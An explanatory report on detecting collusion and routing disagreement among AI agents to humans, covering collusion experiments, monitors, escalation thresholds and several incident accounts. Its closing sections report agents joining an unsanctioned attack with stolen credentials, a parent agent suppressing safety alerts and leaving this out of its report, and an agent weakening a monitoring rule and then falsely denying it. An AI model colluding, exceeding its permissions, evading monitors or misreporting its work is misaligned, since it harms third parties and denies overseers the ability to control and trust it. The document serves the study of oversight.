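The researchers made an initial test with four instances of one model, varying how many had instructions to deceive.

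| Deceivers among four | Mistral-7B as expert | SmolLM-360M as expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest answers scored higher | Honest answers scored higher |
| 2 | Deceptive answers scored higher | Honest answers scored higher |
| 3 | Deceptive answers scored higher | Mixed results |

The smaller expert's results are encouraging, but the test's many deceivers answered separately and had no joint plan. They may be easier to handle than a group that coordinates its answers. A developer who relied on peer prediction would still need another reason to believe that most participants were honest.

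### Measuring collusion in teams of agents

Measuring collusion requires knowing what the agents would have done without it. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in which software can calculate how well every choice serves the team. The agents divided up programming work, scheduled hospital patients or arranged meetings.

They call a group of two or more agents collusive if it steers the team away from its assigned goal by at least a set amount:

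team's score in normal operation − team's score with the group's choices ≥ Δ

They also measured whether the group benefited at the others' expense. An agent's *regret* is the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The group's advantage is:

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the group

If each agent outside the group could have earned 3 more points and each member only 1 more, the group's advantage is 2. A language model separately scored the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

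#### A private channel

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and didn't tell them to collude. They tested 19 models, comparing each team with the same team without the channel. In another condition, they told the pair to maximize its own joint reward.

| | Private channel only | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
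| Models whose message score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The paper concludes that most of the models tended to collude without being told to. The evidence is weak because the count of 11 includes any increase in advantage, however small. If the channel had made no difference, chance would have produced an increase in about half the models.

The paper's statistical tests support a narrower conclusion. The private channel raised the message score by an average of 0.51 points, which was unlikely to be due to chance. The average advantage rose by 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could have been zero or negative. Fifty runs with GPT-4.1-mini showed a significant gain in advantage, but the researchers had chosen that model because its earlier result was high.

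Some of the private messages also resemble ordinary teamwork. In one published example, an agent claims a task that suits its skills, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra way to communicate.

Nakamura and colleagues also found agents that planned in their messages to collude but then often didn't act on the plan. They call this "collusion on paper". An overseer would overestimate the harm by reading only the messages and miss the attempt by checking only the actions. The paper cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, in which agents both exchanged messages and acted.

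#### Reading the channel

The researchers then tested a monitor on pairs of agents instructed to favour themselves. The monitor, another instance of the same model, read the private channel and reported any coordination to the whole team. Over 40 paired runs, the pair's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. In a separate test, some agents spread false claims about another agent's availability. Giving every agent a reliable record of the facts reduced the number that believed the claims from 8 out of 40 to none.

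The monitor worked because the agents had written their plans where it could read them. It would have nothing to read if they coordinated tacitly. Most of the experiments also used teams made up of instances of a single model. The researchers always knew which agents belonged to the group, but an overseer usually won't know which agents to compare.

### Adapting measures against human collusion

Idowu and colleagues divide the measures that governments and companies use against collusion into five types, then suggest how developers could adapt each one.

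| Measure | Use with people | Possible use with AI agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines and bans | Lower rewards, or loss of tools and access | Tracing a joint result to particular agents |
| Leniency | Immunity for the first member to confess | Protection or extra reward for the first agent to report | Checking whether reports are true |
| Monitoring | Screening bids and prices | Logs of messages and actions, with random audits | Telling coordination from similarity |
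| Market design | Sealed bids | Single decisions, limited messages and varied models | Preserving useful cooperation |
| Governance | Staff rotation and outside monitors | Model rotation and separate oversight teams | Reviewing millions of interactions |

Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which pricing programs learned to collude, then largely stopped when prices above the market average drew a large enough sanction. That sanction was easy to define because the software had access to every price, but an overseer has no similar number to measure dishonesty in a code review.

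The third requirement for faked agreement is that no member gains by reporting it. Leniency can give members a reason to report, because each has to worry that another will confess first. In a European price-fixing case among truck manufacturers, MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest giving the largest benefit to the first agent that reports with evidence, and less to those that follow.

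In the reporting example, suppose leniency doubles each instance's chance of reporting, from 20% to 40%. With ten independent instances, the chance that nobody reports falls from 11% to 0.6%. If all ten always make the same decision, that chance falls only from 80% to 60%. Leniency therefore works best alongside the variety that Drexler recommends.

The reward also has to be large enough to outweigh what an agent would gain from a valuable plot, but not so large that agents might invent plots, or repeatedly collude and confess, to collect it. Human whistleblowers can hand over emails and documents, but an agent may offer only its own summary, so the overseer needs logs she can check independently.

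A threat of punishment or a promise of immunity also has less effect on an agent without a lasting identity. A developer can easily copy, reset or slightly alter a model, so a penalty on one version may not affect the next. Restricting communication between agents can make collusion worse if it also prevents an agent from reaching the overseer. She would need to keep a reporting channel open to every agent even if she stopped them from contacting each other.

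Leniency also depends on the members knowing that they are colluding. An agent that learned a collusive habit in training may not represent it internally as collusion, and so may have nothing to confess. Idowu and colleagues suggest using separate agents that earn rewards only for detecting collusion. These agents don't need a confession, but they have to infer collusion from behaviour that a shared error could also explain.

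## Getting a disagreement to a human who can act on it

If three copies of a model disagree about a software change, the programmer has to find out before the change goes live. *Escalation* means passing a case to a human because it meets a stated condition, such as disagreement. It takes four steps:

1. The system records every member's answer and reasons before the members read each other's work or a script merges the answers.
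2. It scores the disagreement, for example by the margin of the vote or the entropy of the answers.
3. It compares the score with a threshold that the developer has chosen.
4. If the score passes the threshold, the system holds the action and sends the answers and reasons to someone with the authority to stop it.

Escalation fails if the reviewer can't block the change or the system doesn't wait for her decision. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the model may already have acted when the review finishes. The monitor can then stop the conversation. OpenAI treats a flag as a reason to review the model's actions, not as proof that it disobeyed. It warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and recommends human approval for consequential actions.

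### Choosing a threshold

Even a reasonable threshold can produce many false alarms. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks, of which 1% are bad, and disagreement among the reviewing models passes the threshold on 80% of the bad tasks and 5% of the good ones. The company would then have 80 bad tasks flagged, along with 495 good ones.

| | Bad tasks | Good tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
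| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

Only 14% of the 575 flagged tasks are bad, because good tasks far outnumber bad ones. The flags are still useful, since a random sample of 575 tasks would include only about six bad ones. If each review takes ten minutes, the overseer needs about 96 hours to check the flagged tasks, compared with 1,667 hours to check every task.

The 20 bad tasks without a flag are harder to find. The reviewing models agreed about them, perhaps because of a shared error, and the tasks are scattered among more than 9,000 good ones. An overseer who checked 500 unflagged tasks at random would expect to find about one bad task. She would need a much larger sample to estimate how many the system misses.

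The next table adds two other thresholds, also invented.

| Threshold | Bad tasks flagged | Good tasks flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are real | Bad tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 1% | 159 | 38% | 40 |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | 575 | 14% | 20 |
| Low | 95% | 20% | 2,075 | 5% | 5 |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one adds 416 reviews and finds 20 more bad tasks, or about 21 reviews for each. Moving from medium to low adds 100 reviews for each additional bad task found. The low threshold therefore makes sense only if catching a bad task is worth more than 100 reviews.

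This calculation assumes the reviewer recognizes every bad task she sees. If a long run of false alarms makes her careless and she catches only half of the flagged bad tasks, the medium threshold stops 40 bad tasks and lets 60 through. The results also depend on how common bad tasks are. If 10% of the tasks were bad, 64% of those flagged at the medium threshold would be bad.

### A set of plausible answers

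A developer can use past cases to set the threshold. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, propose a method called *conformal social choice*, which turns a group's probabilities into a set of plausible answers. It works as follows:

1. Several models discuss a multiple-choice question for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, every model states a probability for each option.
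2. The system averages the models' probabilities.
3. The developer runs the same process on n practice questions with known answers. For each one, she records 1 minus the average probability of the right answer.
4. She chooses α, the share of questions on which she will accept that the set leaves out the right answer. She then sorts the recorded numbers from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the cut-off, q.
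5. For a new question, the system keeps every option with an average probability of at least 1 − q.

If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it sends them to a human, who then has fewer options to consider. If none remains, it asks for a full review.

For example, with 99 practice questions and an α of 5%, the cut-off is the 95th number in the list. If that number is 0.70, the system keeps options with a probability of at least 30%.

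| A | B | C | All other options | Set | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10% | 5% | 0% | A | Acts on A |
| 55% | 40% | 5% | 0% | A, B | Sends A and B to a human |
| 28% | 27% | 25% | 20% | Empty | Asks for a full review |

The second row could come from three models that all prefer A but are each only 55% sure of it. A vote would show unanimous agreement, while this method escalates the question. But this method would still act on A if all three models were wrongly 95% sure of it.

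Wang and colleagues tested the method with models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba on ten-option questions in eight professional fields. As in other experiments, discussion often hid the models' initial disagreement. Of the cases that began with disagreement, 23.9% ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer.

After the last round, the models had reached a wrong consensus in 586 cases. With α at 5%, the method flagged 81.9% of them, or about 480, and would have acted on the other 106. The 81.9% corresponds to the 80% in the invented example. To plan her time, an overseer would also need the equivalent of that example's 5%, which is how often the method escalates a question the models answered correctly.

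In each field, when the method reached a single answer before the last round, that answer was right 90.0–96.8% of the time. This was up to 22.1 percentage points better than acting as soon as the models agreed. The improvement came from leaving more of the difficult questions to people, not from better reasoning by the models.

Simpler rules, such as escalating whenever the top probability is too low, caught about as many cases of wrong consensus as conformal social choice. Conformal social choice adds a set of plausible answers and a guarantee that the set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds even if the models' stated probabilities are inaccurate, though poor probabilities can make the sets larger.

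#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the practice questions and the new question to be *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that they are like random draws from the same pool. A new kind of software fault would break this assumption, so the guarantee may fail on the unfamiliar inputs that most need a human. The developer must also repeat the calibration if she changes the models or the way they discuss questions.

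Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all questions. With α at 5%, the set may leave out the right answer on 50 of 1,000 questions. If the system acts alone on 500 of the 1,000 and all 50 misses fall among them, it acts wrongly on 10% of the questions it handles alone.

The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance. A system that acts as soon as a round leaves only one answer has several chances to settle on a wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured how well this early stopping worked but gave no guarantee for it.

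### When a minority should overturn a majority

A human reviewer can side with the minority after reading its reasons. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, looked for a way to decide automatically when to side with the minority. Three models from different developers answered 1,754 questions alone, then discussed them for two rounds. They still split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these (25.5%). A perfect rule for choosing between the two sides would have raised overall accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

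The researchers trained a small classifier to estimate the chance that the minority was right. It uses 22 features of the discussion, including:

- whether the minority kept its position throughout
- whether either side introduced new arguments
- how many models changed their answers
- how GPT-4o, which did not see the right answer, rated each side's reasoning

The system overturns the majority only when the estimated chance passes a threshold. He and colleagues set this threshold separately for each collection of questions, so that the system would preserve at least 95% of the majority's right answers. They measured the benefit as:

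net gain = (right overturns − wrong overturns) / all questions

The classifier was right in 81.2% of the cases where it overturned the majority, and it produced a net gain on all six collections. A language model that read the discussions and chose a side restored more correct minority answers, but it also overturned so many correct majorities that the result was worse than keeping the majority vote. He et al. suggest that a language model tends to miss the same errors as the debaters. Their classifier only partly avoids this problem, because eight of its features come from GPT-4o.

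The net-gain formula treats a wrong overturn as doing as much harm as a right one does good. But in the software example, holding the change while the programmer tries to reach the customer records might take her an hour, while releasing a real fault could expose every customer. If a lone objector is right 25.5% of the time, a check is worthwhile whenever the harm it could prevent is more than about four times the burden of checking. That percentage comes from test questions, so a developer would need her own figure for code reviews.

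### Different reasons or different conclusions

The right person to consult can depend on why the members disagree. In the content-moderation experiment with five differently instructed instances, Wawer and Chudziak compared the instances' decisions and the text of their reasoning. They sorted the posts into four groups and proposed a default action for each group. The last column gives the average disagreement among human annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1.

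| Reasoning | Decisions | Default action | Posts | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | Accept the decision and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Similar | Same | Accept the decision | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Different | Get more context or discuss further | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Different | Send to a human | 76 | 0.782 |

Agents that reason differently may have understood the post differently, and more context could resolve the disagreement. If they describe the post the same way but reach different decisions, they probably weigh its harms and benefits differently, and a person should make that judgement. Other rules can override these defaults. A high-risk post goes to a human even if every agent agrees, and a low-risk one can skip review if a person's time is too expensive.

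People disagreed much more about posts on which the agents' decisions differed. Among these posts, human disagreement was similar whether or not the agents' reasoning also differed, with averages of 0.751 and 0.782. The results therefore support escalating posts with conflicting decisions more strongly than handling those posts differently based on whether the reasoning also conflicts.

The agents' reasoning mattered more when their decisions matched. People disagreed less about posts where the agents agreed for different reasons than about posts where the agents also reasoned alike. This casts some doubt on the default of accepting the second group without further explanation, although that group has only 24 posts. Agents that reason alike may also share a mistake, so an overseer has some reason to trust agreement more when it comes from different arguments.

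Wawer and Chudziak also tested how well the groups identified the posts that people disagreed about most.

| What triggers a flag | Flags that were right | High-disagreement posts found |
|---|---|---|
| Group, based on reasoning and decisions | 40.1% | 84.5% |
| Different reasoning alone | 34.7% | 91.5% |
| Random choice | 33.3% | 50.5% |

Using the decisions as well as the reasoning gave somewhat fewer false alarms. But judging by the figures, even this method flagged about 70% of the posts, too many for most moderation teams to review. The researchers did not measure whether the default actions led to better decisions.

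### One refusal among hundreds of agents

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show what can happen when an agent objects but has no working way to reach a person. In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Some found a way to communicate, and a group of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack. Many recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task but continued. One said it did so because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

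At least one agent refused, concluding that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away. Others objected to particular steps. One avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the company's stolen credentials. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea.

METR found no agent that tried to alert a person, and only three to six that considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, including one that asked the other agents for urgent containment after seeing a private key in a log.

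These findings come from about 1,300 records, most of them too long for people to read in full. METR relied on AI agents to search them and warns that the agents were often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The search may have missed other refusals or attempts to raise an alarm.

The four conditions for useful disagreement help to locate the failure:

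- **The members differed, but only slightly.** About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of one internal model, and refusals were rare.
- **The difference barely showed.** The refusing agent explained itself in its private reasoning and sent no warning to a person.
- **Apparently nobody saw it in time.** METR's investigators arrived more than two weeks after the attack had ended.
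- **Nobody had the chance to act on it.** Someone at OpenAI might have stopped the agents, but the objection never reached a person during the attack.

A threshold based on the size of the disagreement would not have helped much. If one agent refuses and 700 take part, the entropy of their decisions is about 0.016 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. An overseer would have needed a rule based on the content of the objection, such as sending any report of an attack to a person, even if only one agent makes it.

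### A subagent overruled by its parent

In October, a subagent did voice its objection. OpenAI disclosed the case on its Alignment Research Blog on October 20, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes it in detail. A researcher had asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employees' comments on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and told it not to post anything there while it searched.

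When a safety monitor stalled during this work, the agent first decided that the instruction did not also cover automatic safety alerts. Its subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The parent agent then changed its mind and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts, and the subagent complied. The monitor kept recording problems, but nobody received an alert. The parent told the researcher only that no messages had been sent.

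Here the first two conditions held, because the agents disagreed and the subagent stated its view. The third failed because the warning went only to the parent, which had authority over the subagent and disagreed with it, and the parent's final report left the warning out. As a result, the fourth failed too. The researcher could have explained that the instruction did not cover safety alerts, but didn't know the question had come up.

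A second case three days later involved no such objection. Another agent had told an agent running on GPT-6 Astra never to disable a safety monitor. When Astra delegated the work, it weakened this requirement to "as appropriate". Both Astra and its subagent took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor, so there was no disagreement to escalate. The user later asked Astra directly whether it had removed the monitor, and it falsely said no. To find out, the user would have had to inspect the code.

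Neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team, and no automatic system stopped either run. OpenAI has since specifically instructed its automated reviewer to block attempts to disable this kind of monitoring. The reviewer was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, so the change needs testing. OpenAI also plans to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet its monitoring requirements.

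OpenAI doesn't yet know why the agents acted as they did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that the company is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. In one planned test, it will restart agents from the same point many times and compare what they do. If most copies keep the alerts on, the parent agent's decision may have been an unlucky sample. If most turn them off, adding more instances of the same model would be a poor safeguard.

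A developer can address the reporting problem without waiting for that explanation. She can give every subagent a channel to a person, prevent its parent from closing that channel, and make the software hold any change to monitoring until the person replies. With these measures in place in October, the subagent's warning could have reached the researcher before the alerts stopped. In July, a reporting channel might have helped the agents that saw no way to reach anyone, but not those that thought reporting was someone else's job. For those, the developer would need to state in their instructions that reporting is part of the task, and run a separate monitor that can raise an alarm when they stay silent.
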